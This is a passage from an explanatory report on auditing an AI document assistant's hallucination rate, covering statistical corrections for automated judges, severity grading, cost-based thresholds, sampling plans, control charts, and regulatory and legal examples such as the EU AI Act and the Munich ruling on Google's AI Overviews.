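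The formula can't correct for missed errors when the judge flags nothing, so people need to check some unflagged answers every time. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. The researchers also point out that the sensitivity has to use the same unit as the flagged share. A judge that catches 80% of false claims may catch a different share of bad answers.

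Measuring a judge's error rates is expensive, so auditors may want to reuse rates measured on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new answers contain a different share of errors, as long as the judge's error rates on sound answers and on bad ones stay the same. That condition often fails when the answers come from another model. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured the gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate (*S* − *F* in the formula above) for a judge grading biology answers, and found 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Because the correction divides by this gap, a small mismatch in the error rates can produce a large error in the estimate when the gap is small. In the biology test, using one set of error rates for both models made the less accurate one look better, and the interval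 suggested confidence in that wrong result.

The audit team should therefore remeasure the judge's error rates whenever the assistant's model changes, even if the judge stays the same. This is especially important when the team compares the assistant before and after a repair.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a hallucination rate based on automatic grades without estimating the judge's two error rates separately. Auditors have people grade a small random sample of answers, run the judge on the same answers, and subtract the human-graded rate from the judge's rate. They then subtract that difference from the judge's rate on a much larger set.

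In the invented example, the judge flags 7.25% of 10,000 answers. People grade 400 other answers, drawn at random from the same month, and find 12 hallucinated. The judge flags 30 of these 400, catching 10 of the 12 and adding 20 false alarms. Its rate on this sample is therefore 7.5%, which is 4.5 points higher than the 3.0% people found. Subtracting this excess from 7.25% gives an estimate of 2.75% for the month.

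This removes the judge's average error, but it adds noise from all 22 disagreements. A later version, PPI++, therefore uses only part of the judge's information:

human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-graded sample)

When *λ* is 1, this is the original method, and when it is 0, the judge has no influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of *λ* that minimises the variance, which depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. For the invented counts, this value is about 0.32.

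| Method (invented figures) | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human grades only | 3.0% | ± 1.7 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 2.75% | ± 2.3 points |
| PPI++ with *λ* = 0.32 | 2.9% | ± 1.5 points |

All three margins use the simple formula so that they are comparable. The original method is less precise than using the human grades alone, while PPI++ with 400 human grades is about as precise as 530 human grades without the judge. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The invented judge, at about 0.26, falls between these thresholds and saves little work.

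Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no grades the best choice of *λ* makes PPI++ as precise as any method can be under their assumptions. However, prediction-powered inference requires people to grade a random sample of the answers the team wants to describe. If they grade mostly complaints, or answers from an earlier month with a different error rate, the result can be biased. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. PPI++ is the better choice for a team that can draw a fresh random sample each month. With very few human grades, the estimate of *λ* also becomes unreliable, and Arawjo's software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15.

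### Whether a judge saves human work

People who grade answers to calibrate the judge could instead spend that time estimating the hallucination rate directly. Choi and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels. Eight models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and eight answered questions from MMMU-Pro, which includes images. On each benchmark, every model also judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model.

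For each pair, the researchers calculated how many human labels an auditor would need to reach the same precision by checking answers directly and by calibrating a judge for the Rogan–Gladen correction. Using the judge required fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none of the 56 on MMMU-Pro. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, checking directly would have required 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge.

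A judge's accuracy poorly predicted how many human labels it would save. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. When a model is usually right, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, including many of the wrong answers, but the savings depend on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. By the same formula, using the invented judge would take about three times as many human labels as direct checking. At a hallucination rate of 3% and a sensitivity of 80%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 1.6% before it saved any labels.

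The comparison's idealised assumptions mostly favour the judge. It assumes unlimited automatic grades and the best possible mix of right and wrong answers for calibration, and it leaves out the work of finding those answers. When Choi and colleagues added the cost of running the judge, the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair.

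The test was also harder on judges than many audits would be, because they saw the question and the chosen answer but no reference material. A judge that can read the contract may make fewer mistakes. Choi and colleagues also didn't test PPI++, which can give a weak judge little influence on the estimate. Their result is a good reason to calculate the likely savings before building an automated judge, but a judge could still produce savings in some audits. A judge can also help find bad answers to repair, even if it doesn't improve the estimate of the rate.

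### Looking at results before the audit ends

The 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies to one calculation at a sample size chosen in advance. It doesn't hold for an auditor who grades answers every day and recalculates the interval each time, perhaps stopping once the rate looks clear, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19% instead of 5%. An auditor who stops at the first reassuring result is especially likely to be misled.

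Anytime-valid inference solves this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate, however many there are. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds its confidence sequence from imaginary bets. For each possible rate, a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the rate is true, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor therefore rules out a rate if the stake bet against it reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval.

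In a simplified version for the invented assistant, a gambler bets that the hallucination rate is lower than 5%. Each sound answer multiplies the stake by 1.02, and each hallucinated one multiplies it by 0.62. The bet is fair if the true rate is 5%, because the average multiplier is then 0.95 × 1.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 1. After 400 answers with 12 hallucinated, the stake is about 7 times its starting value, and the auditor can't yet rule out 5%. If the next 400 give the same result, the stake reaches about 49 times its starting value, and the auditor can rule out 5% and stop. Each bet must depend only on past results, because a gambler who could see the next grade before betting would always win.

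Being able to check the results at any time requires a wider interval than checking once at the end. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, with about 2,000 human labels for 10,000 items, the final interval was about 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for their single-check method.

Gao and colleagues reduce the number of human labels needed by choosing which items people grade. Their system uses earlier labels to estimate how predictable the human verdict is for each new item, and sends the less predictable ones to people more often. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and the estimate gives more weight to items that were unlikely to be chosen, which prevents bias. They tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two chatbots, by measuring how often an AI judge agreed with human preferences. It needed about 870 human labels to reach an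 interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. In the simulations, sending people the items on which several AI judges disagreed most did markedly worse than choosing items at random.

The guarantee assumes that the answers keep coming from the same mix and that human labels contain no errors. If the company updates the assistant's model mid-month, the auditor has to start a new sequence, because the old one would combine two different rates. For the invented team's monthly sample, it is simpler to fix the size at 400 and calculate the interval once, after reviewers have finished. A confidence sequence is more useful if reviewers grade some answers every day and management wants to act as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

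## Grading severity and setting thresholds

In the hypothetical audit of 400 answers, the hallucination rate was 3.0%, with an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. To decide whether employees may keep using the assistant, management needs limits that it wrote down before the audit. The right limits depend on how much harm errors cause, so the team has to grade the errors as well as count them.

### Why one overall rate is not enough

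*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026), a study of how European law treats accuracy, begins with an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. If two in every 1,000 users had the disease, that program would be right about the other 998 and miss both patients. Overall accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm over a healthy mole.

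A hallucination rate has the same weakness because it doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Two versions of the document assistant could both get 3% of answers wrong, one by giving wrong page numbers and the other by giving wrong deadlines for ending contracts. An overall rate can also hide differences between topics. In the invented stratified audit, a single decision based on the overall 4.5% would have been too lenient for contracts and probably too strict for staff policies.

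### A severity scale

A severity grade should reflect how much harm an error could do if someone relied on it, how likely that person is to notice it in time, and how easily the company could undo the result. The invented team uses three grades.

| Error (invented) | Harm if relied on | Would the employee notice? | Can the company undo it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong page number for a correct clause | A minute lost | Yes, on opening the page | Yes | Minor |
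| Contract penalty that does not exist | Company withholds money it owes | Probably not | Yes, by paying late with interest | Moderate |
| Deadline for ending a contract given as a month too late | Company pays for another year | Not until the deadline has passed | No | Severe |

The team first grades an error by its harm, then adjusts the grade. It raises the grade by one step if the error is harmful, the employee would probably miss it, and the company couldn't undo the result. It lowers the grade by one step if almost anyone would notice the error before acting. The team doesn't score each column from 1 to 3 and add the scores, because the totals can be misleading. A trivial error that nobody notices or can undo would score 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, while a very harmful one that is obvious and easy to reverse would score 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

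Reviewers should grade the harm an error could do, even if nobody acted on it. Otherwise the same wrong deadline would be severe one month and minor the next, depending on who read it. Reviewers also need advice from the people who use the answers, since someone who has never managed a supplier may not know that missing a deadline renews the contract for a year. Samples contain few errors (12 in the latest), so two people can grade all of them independently.

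### Errors that call for action after one case

Some errors are serious enough that the company should act on a single case, however it is found. The monthly sample is a poor way to find them. Suppose 12 of the month's 20,000 answers contain a severe error. The sample includes one answer in 50, so the chance that it misses all 12 is about 0.98^12, or 78%. The team therefore also needs a button for reporting errors, extra samples from dangerous topics, and log searches for answers that mention deadlines.

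The rule should name both the event and the action it triggers. If the hypothetical assistant gives a wrong deadline for ending a contract, the team stops it the same day from answering questions about deadlines, warns employees who received similar answers, and finds the cause before restoring the feature. Shutting down the whole assistant would usually go too far. At 20,000 answers a month, a severe error will eventually happen, and if each one led to a shutdown, managers would be under pressure to stop grading errors as severe.

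### Deriving a threshold from costs

For the more common errors, the company can set a threshold at the rate where the cost of wrong answers cancels out the benefit of using the system. In the invented company, each answer saves time worth $8 compared with asking the legal or personnel department, and an error that reaches the employee costs $400 on average. For now, assume that the departments' own answers are always right. At an error rate *r*, the average value of an answer is 8 − 400*r* dollars, which is zero when

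*r* = 8 ÷ 400 = 2%

Now suppose a reviewer reads every answer before the employee receives it and catches 60% of the errors. The other 40% still get through, so each error the assistant makes costs an average of 0.4 × $400, or $160. The break-even rate rises to 8 ÷ 160, or 5%. In general, if an answer saves *s*, an error that reaches the user costs *C*, and reviewers catch a share *k* of errors, the break-even rate is

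*s* ÷ (*C* × (1 − *k*))

| Error rate | Value per answer without review | Value per answer with review, before its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.00 | $6.40 |
| 2% | $0 | $4.80 |
| 3% | −$4.00 | $3.20 |
| 5% | −$12.00 | $0 |
| 8% | −$24.00 | −$4.80 |

Management turns these results into three bands:

- below 2%, employees may use the assistant without review
- from 2% to 5%, a reviewer checks every answer
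- above 5%, the company withdraws the assistant

The cost of reviewers' time narrows the middle band. If review costs $2 per answer, the value with review falls to 6 − 160*r* dollars and the upper limit drops from 5% to 3.75%. Review then prevents more harm than it costs whenever the error rate is above 2 ÷ 240, or about 0.8%. A company that wanted the most value from the assistant would therefore start reviewing answers at that rate, well below the 2% limit where unreviewed use starts to lose money. The rest of the example leaves out the cost of review to keep the bands simple.

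The 60% catch rate also needs checking. The upper limit falls to 3.3% if reviewers catch only 40% of errors and rises to 10% if they catch 80%. The team can plant errors in copies of sound answers and count how many the reviewers find, as it did for the automated judge. It should repeat the test periodically, because people who see mostly correct answers may stop reading closely. NIST lists this kind of over-reliance among the risks of generative AI.

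### Where the average cost comes from

The $400 is an average over errors of very different severity.

| Grade (invented figures) | Share of errors | Cost of each | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 70% | $20 | $14 |
| Moderate | 28% | $450 | $126 |
| Severe | 2% | $13,000 | $260 |
| All errors | 100% | | $400 |

Severe errors make up 2% of all errors but 65% of the cost. One severe error cancels out the savings from 1,625 answers. If their share rose to 4% and the share of minor errors fell to 68%, the average cost per error would be about $660 and the break-even rate for unreviewed use would drop to 1.2%. An assistant with an error rate of 1.5% would then belong in the review band, even though its overall error rate hadn't changed.

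The audit can hardly detect such a shift. At a hallucination rate of 3%, the assistant makes about 600 errors a month, of which 12 are severe, and the sample usually contains none of those 12. The company has to estimate the share of severe errors from several months of audits and reports combined, and the estimate will remain uncertain. It should therefore calculate the threshold for a plausible range of costs. The limit for unreviewed use is 4% if an error costs $200 on average, and 1% if it costs $800.

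### Applying the bands to the audit

The estimate of 3.0% falls in the review band, but the interval of 1.7% to 5.2% spans all three bands. The true rate could be low enough for unreviewed use or high enough for withdrawal, so the audit has to continue.

In the meantime, the company can limit its possible losses by keeping the assistant in use with review. If the true rate is 5.2%, a month of use would lose about $256,000 without review, compared with about $6,400 plus the cost of reviewing. If the true rate is 1.7%, the company would lose only some time on unnecessary review.

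If the team grades another 400 answers and finds 12 more errors, the combined 95% interval is 2.0% to 4.4%, just inside the review band. But this is a second look at the results, so the team should use 97.5% intervals for both looks. It would then need about 1,000 answers in total, again with 3% wrong, to get an interval of 2.0% to 4.5%. Before drawing the second sample, the team should fix its size and decide that the stricter action applies if the interval still crosses a limit.

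How much of the interval must lie within the limit is a choice about risk, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out. The invented company lets employees use the assistant without review only if the whole interval is below 2%. A company with less at stake could require only that the estimate be below 2%, even if the interval extends above it. It would then approve more unsafe systems but have far fewer answers to grade.

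Management should also apply the bands to each topic. In the stratified audit, the interval for contract answers ran from 6.6% to 14.9%, entirely above 5%, so the company could have withdrawn the assistant from contract questions without grading another answer. A contract error probably costs more than the $400 average, which would lower the limit for that topic.

### Human performance and previous versions

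Many organisations would rather ask whether the system is as good as a person. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the comparison depends on which person the system is compared with and what job it does. A melanoma detector that replaced yearly check-ups by dermatologists would have to do better than dermatologists. One that only supplemented visits to a family doctor, or decided which patients a specialist should see first, could be useful with lower accuracy. If the system does something nobody did before, there is no human standard, so the organisation has to decide directly which harms it will accept.

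Human error rates also affect the cost calculation. The 2% limit assumed that the legal and personnel departments never make mistakes. Suppose an audit of their replies, with the same reviewers and rules, finds that 3% are wrong and that these errors are just as costly. The assistant then causes extra harm only when its error rate is above 3%, and the break-even rate for unreviewed use is 3% + 2%, or 5%. This could justify a higher limit, but only if the company measures the human rate properly. The errors may also differ in kind, since an unsure lawyer may ask a colleague, while an assistant with an outdated document may give the same wrong answer to 300 employees in a week.

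The previous version is the easiest standard to use because the team already has its results. It is useful for spotting a bad update, but it is a weak limit on its own. If the old version got 8% of answers wrong and the new one gets 7% wrong, the new one is better, but the company should still withdraw it. Small increases in the error rate can also add up. If the rule allows each release to be half a percentage point worse than the last, four releases can raise the rate from 2% to 4% without breaking it.

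Small changes in the error rate are hard to measure. The team would have to grade about 5,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4%, using a conventional test at the 5% level and separate random samples. It may need fewer if it runs both versions on the same questions. The team should use the cost-based limit to decide whether people may use the system, and can compare an update with the previous version to see whether it needs a closer look before release.

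### A sampling plan for routine checks

Once a full audit has cleared the assistant for unreviewed use, the team may want a smaller pass-or-fail check. Factories use this approach, called acceptance sampling, to decide whether to accept a batch of parts by inspecting a few of them. In an invented example, the team checks 300 randomly chosen answers and accepts the system if 8 or fewer contain a hallucination.

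The plan's quality depends on how often it passes good and bad systems. If the true error rate is *r*, the expected number of errors is *m* = 300*r*. When errors are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the approximate chance of finding exactly *k* of them:

e⁻ᵐ × *m*ᵏ ÷ *k*!

Here e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! is 1). Adding the results for *k* = 0 to 8 gives the chance that the system passes.

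| True error rate | Expected errors in 300 answers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99.6% |
| 2% | 6 | 85% |
| 3% | 9 | 46% |
| 4% | 12 | 16% |
| 5% | 15 | 4% |

The plan rarely passes a system with a 5% error rate, but it fails one with a 2% error rate about 15% of the time. A failure should therefore lead to a full audit rather than immediate withdrawal, with all answers reviewed until the audit is finished.

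A pass doesn't establish that a system's error rate is below 2%. Eight errors in 300 answers is a rate of 2.7%, with an interval of 1.4% to 5.2%, and a system with a 3% error rate, which belongs in the review band, passes almost half the time. To establish a rate below 2%, the team could check 1,200 answers and accept 15 or fewer errors. Under this plan, a system with a 2% error rate passes only about 3% of the time and one with a 1% error rate passes about 84% of the time, but the team has to grade four times as many answers.

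Severe errors need an acceptance number of zero in either plan. The single-case rule still applies if the system passes on its total.

### What outside rules require

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law or official standard from which an organisation might take its threshold, but its accuracy requirement does not specify a number. The requirement applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses such as education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products such as MRI scanners. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life and makes providers declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use.

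The Act requires providers to set their own limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, which is close to what a hallucination audit does. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, providers must also explain in their technical documentation why their metrics are appropriate, and state accuracy for relevant groups of people as well as overall, so reporting only an overall hallucination rate would not be enough.

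These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The invented assistant probably isn't high-risk while it only looks up documents, but a version that ranked job applicants would be.

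The standards are unlikely to set the missing accuracy threshold. European standards bodies were still drafting the accuracy standard in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and document metrics, but to let providers, and ultimately enforcement authorities, decide what level is acceptable. Like IMDA, they reject a uniform threshold.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary profile on generative AI doesn't set a maximum rate for false content either. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and suggests that organisations direct their efforts accordingly. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. The severity grades and cost calculation are one way to express this definition of risk in numbers.

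### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Courts may hold a company responsible for a single false answer, whatever its error rate. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false statements about two publishers (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked the publishers to subscription scams and to unrelated companies. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

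The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview contained conclusions that were in none of the linked pages. Under the German rules the court applied, the publishers didn't have to prove that Google was at fault. Google argued that users could check the links and knew that they should. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free the person who made it from liability. It added that the overview gave no sign of being unreliable. The court also found that Google could have compared the overview with the linked pages, which is the faithfulness check that auditors use.

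By the time of the ruling, Google's search engine was showing different text. The court still saw a risk of repetition, since Google had given no binding undertaking and couldn't rule out that its software would produce the statements again. An audit team has the same problem when an error disappears after a complaint, because the model may repeat it the next time someone asks the same question.

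*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google responded that the "vast majority" of its overviews are accurate. That may be true, but nothing in the court's reasoning makes a low error rate a defence. The ruling is limited as a precedent because it is an interim injunction from a lower court under German law, it did not rely on the AI Act, and Google said it would appeal. Even so, a company whose system writes about outside people or businesses has good reason to treat a single false accusation as enough to require action.

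### The Washington Post's podcasts

A limit is useful only if the organisation acts on it. In December 2025 the *Washington Post* launched "Your Personal Podcast", which uses AI to turn its journalism into personalised audio programmes. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’*, published by the news site Semafor, that the newsroom's testers had judged each script publishable or not publishable, and that between 68% and 84% had failed in three rounds of internal tests. The reviewers doubted that more small changes to the AI's instructions would help much, but the product team recommended releasing the podcasts anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

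Testers could fail a script for any fault, so those percentages are not hallucination rates. Testers were also told to fail a script when in doubt, but this caution alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even if half of the failures were doubtful, at least 34% of scripts would still have failed. After the launch, staff described errors that ranged from mispronounced words to invented quotations. Pass-or-fail marks don't distinguish between these errors, so severity grades would have given the *Post* a much better basis for its decision.

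The *Post* defended the podcasts as a beta version and said it fully launches products only if they prove successful with customers. Testing an unfinished product in public can be reasonable when errors do little harm, but a false quotation can damage the person it misquotes, and few listeners can recognise one. OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025) reported that a note in the app advised listeners to check the podcast against its source material, but doing so removes much of the convenience of a podcast. Tani's account mentions no failure rate that would have stopped the release. If the *Post* had agreed on one before testing, the product team would have had to argue openly for an exception.

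### Are thresholds arbitrary?

A threshold looks more precise than it is. The 2% limit depends on a guess that an average error costs $400, and nothing important changes between 1.9% and 2.1%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that any threshold contains a value judgement about how much harm is tolerable. A company without a threshold makes the same judgement when it keeps using the system, usually without writing down its reasons. If the calculation is written down, a manager who thinks an average error costs $800 can say so and see that the limit should be 1%.

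The cost calculation has a more serious flaw: it includes only the costs someone thought to count. In the invented company's case, an error mostly costs the company itself. In the Munich case, the false statements harmed the two publishers, while Google benefited from the overviews. A company that counted only its own losses would set its limit too high, so the calculation should include harm to outsiders. Some of that harm has no sensible price. A company should not trade a risk of serious injury against minutes saved, and the single-case rule handles such errors better.

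### Can people game them?

Any limit on the error rate gives people a reason to look for easy ways to meet it. A team could make the assistant refuse more questions, pad its answers with harmless claims, or grade severe errors as moderate. The remedies are to set a minimum share of questions the assistant must answer, to measure the error rate per answer as well as per claim, and to have the grading done by people who aren't responsible for the product's success.

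Repeated testing is harder to spot. Norman and colleagues describe a 2015 case in which one research team submitted 200 models to a contest's scoring data, more than all the other entrants combined, and then claimed a 10.2% improvement over the best previous result. Repeated attempts also make a system more likely to pass the sampling plan. A system with a 5% error rate has about a 4% chance of passing on a single sample of 300, but about a 32% chance of passing at least once if the team draws ten separate samples. The company should therefore record every attempt, require a real change to the system before a retest, and include the earlier failures in the report.

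Management may also be tempted to move the limit after seeing the result. It needs some freedom to revise the limit, because costs change and the first estimates may be wrong. But a new limit should apply only from the next audit, and the reason for it should be recorded. Otherwise, a system that has just failed with an error rate of 5.5% could pass because someone raised the limit to 6%.

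## When to audit, and how finance schedules it

An audit result describes the assistant as it was when employees asked the sampled questions. If the invented assistant passes in March and the company replaces its search software in April, the March result may no longer hold. The company needs an audit before release and another after any change likely to affect the answers. It also needs audits at regular intervals, because it won't notice every change.

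### Before release and after a change

Only an audit before release can prevent harm altogether, but a pass is provisional until the team repeats the audit on real questions from the first month of use.

The company has to decide in advance which changes after release will trigger an audit. If every small edit required a full audit, engineers would put off useful repairs or stop reporting their edits. The invented company uses the following rules.

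| Change | How it can affect the error rate | Check before employees use it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It may guess more often or write longer answers | Full audit |
| Edited instructions | New wording can change when the assistant declines | Full audit if the edit concerns refusals or sources, otherwise a small sample |
| New documents | Old and new versions of a contract may sit side by side | Sample of questions about the new documents |
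| New group of users | They ask different questions | New estimate with the new mix of questions |

Edits to the instructions look harmless but can have large effects, as when one added statement about penalties more than tripled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers.

A new group of users can push the rate over a limit even if the software stays the same. Suppose the company opens the assistant to the purchasing department, and contracts rise from a fifth of all questions to half, with policies at 30% and manuals at 20%. With the error rates from the stratified audit, the overall rate rises from 4.5% to

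0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 6.6%

which is above the 5% limit for withdrawal.

The document collection changes every day, so the company can't audit each new file. It could require an audit when someone adds a new type of document or replaces more than a tenth of the collection. Small changes also add up, so it would be sensible to audit after, say, ten minor edits.

### When the supplier changes the model

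Many companies rent a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers. The assistant sends each question and the fetched passages to the supplier and receives text back. The supplier can replace the model behind a product name, change its filters or hidden instructions, or alter how long it reasons before answering, and none of these changes would appear in the buyer's own records.

A vendor can update a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Even if an update reduces errors on average, it may make the model worse at reading a particular company's contracts.

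A buyer can ask the supplier for a fixed version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. The buyer can also record any version label the supplier returns with each answer, and put the same set of questions to the assistant every day. The team should compare the number of errors from day to day and ignore changes in wording, which occur even when the model hasn't changed.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

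If a change happens at a random time, the next audit is on average half an interval away, which is about six and a half weeks for quarterly audits and two weeks for monthly ones. Grading the sample adds to the delay. The invented assistant gives about 4,600 answers a week. If its error rate jumps from 2% to 6%, employees receive about 185 more bad answers each week, or about 1,200 over the average wait for a quarterly audit.

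The right interval between audits depends on how quickly errors do harm and how often the system changes. A company can run full audits less often if it has a quicker way of noticing problems between them.

### A control chart for the assistant

One such method is a control chart, which plots the number of errors in equal-sized samples taken at regular intervals and marks an alarm level that the count would rarely reach by chance.

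Suppose the invented company has repaired its assistant and the error rate has settled at 2%. Each week the team grades 200 randomly chosen answers, so it expects about four errors. An unchanged assistant produces between one and eight errors in 96% of weeks, by the Poisson formula used for the sampling plan. The team sets the alarm at 10 errors, which an unchanged assistant would reach roughly once in 120 weeks.

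If the true rate jumps to 6%, the expected number of errors rises to 12, and the chance of finding at least 10 in the first week is about 76%. The chance of an alarm within two weeks is about 94%. Lowering the alarm level to eight would catch the jump in the first week 91% of the time, but it would cause two or three false alarms a year, and people might start to ignore them.

A smaller sample takes less work but delays the alarm. Each row below uses the lowest alarm level that limits false alarms to under 1% of weeks.

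| Answers graded per week | Alarm level | False alarms | Jump to 6% caught in first week | Average weeks to alarm at 6% | Average weeks to alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 errors | 0.4% | 18% | 5.4 | 19 |
| 100 | 7 errors | 0.5% | 39% | 2.5 | 9 |
| 200 | 10 errors | 0.8% | 76% | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 16 errors | 0.8% | 97% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

If the team grades 50 answers a week, employees would receive about 1,000 extra bad answers before an alarm, on average, compared with about 240 if it grades 200. But at 15 minutes per answer, grading 200 takes 50 hours a week instead of 12.5, or 1,950 more hours a year. If the error rate jumps to 6% once a year, the larger sample would prevent about 755 bad answers, worth about $121,000 at the earlier figure of $160 per error with review. The larger sample therefore saves money if an hour of grading costs less than about $62.

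The chart is slow to detect small increases. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, a weekly sample of 200 takes 12 weeks on average to trigger the alarm. To detect the increase sooner, the team could also add up the results over four weeks. At the original 2% rate, it would expect 16 errors in 800 answers and could set a second alarm at 25, which an unchanged assistant would reach about 2% of the time. At a true rate of 3%, this alarm has a 45% chance of going off, compared with 30% for the weekly alarm over the same four weeks.

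### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but not necessarily that the error rate is over a limit. Ten errors in 200 answers is a rate of 5%, but the interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. The alarm should therefore start a full audit, and in the meantime the company can restrict the assistant or return to an earlier version.

The cause may lie outside the model. A new reviewer may be stricter than the last one. Or 300 employees may ask about the same new leave rule in one week, and the assistant may get it wrong every time. A sample of 200 would contain about 13 of those answers, enough to set off the alarm on their own. These errors are real, but correcting one document may fix them.

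Very low counts also deserve attention. An unchanged assistant would have an error-free week about 2% of the time, but two in a row only about once in 3,000 pairs of weeks. The assistant may have improved, or the graders may have stopped reading carefully.

An automated judge is more useful for detecting changes in the error rate than for estimating it. The invented judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, could grade all 4,600 answers each week. It would flag about 300 answers at a true error rate of 2% and about 440 at 6%. Chance would seldom move the count by more than 50, so the jump would be obvious within a week, with no human grading. But a rise in the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8% would also produce about 440 flags. People would have to grade a random sample to find out whether the error rate or the judge's false-alarm rate had changed.

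### Model risk management in banks

Banks have long used statistical models to make decisions such as whom to lend to. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued detailed guidance on checking these models, known as SR 11-7. They warned of losses from decisions based on models that were "incorrect or misused". The discipline described in the guidance is called model risk management.

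On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The new text, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the main parts of that discipline, and each has a counterpart in a hallucination audit.

The inventory is a list of every model in use or under development, with enough information to judge its risks. For a language model, a useful entry would include the model version, the instructions, the document collection, the person responsible and the date of the last audit. Without this list, a bank can't tell which of its tools a supplier's update affects.

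Risk tiers determine how much checking each model gets. The guidance bases them on materiality, which combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the model for). A bank may only need to list an immaterial model and watch its performance, while a material one needs rigorous oversight. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 2011 guidance offered no method for sorting models into tiers.

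Validation tests whether a model performs as expected, and generally takes place before first use. It includes a review of the design and an outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what really happened, much as an auditor compares answers with verified facts. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance recommends telling users about the model's limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

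The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. The *Washington Post*'s testers seem to have lacked that seniority, since the paper went ahead with its podcasts despite the low pass rates they found.

Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change. The guidance applies this monitoring to models bought from outside suppliers, even when the supplier won't reveal the code or data. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that several models share. For example, if a bank builds five assistants on the same hosted model, one update could change all five overnight.

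### Generative AI falls outside the new guidance

SR 26-2 does not cover language models that write text. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain within its scope. For example, the guidance covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that explains the score to a customer.

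The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for anything excluded. An opinion article in American Banker (2026) objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many AI concerns on their own. The objection is fair, although a bank can still choose to apply the same methods to a chatbot. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that examiners were already extending their existing tools for model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection to assess banks' AI.

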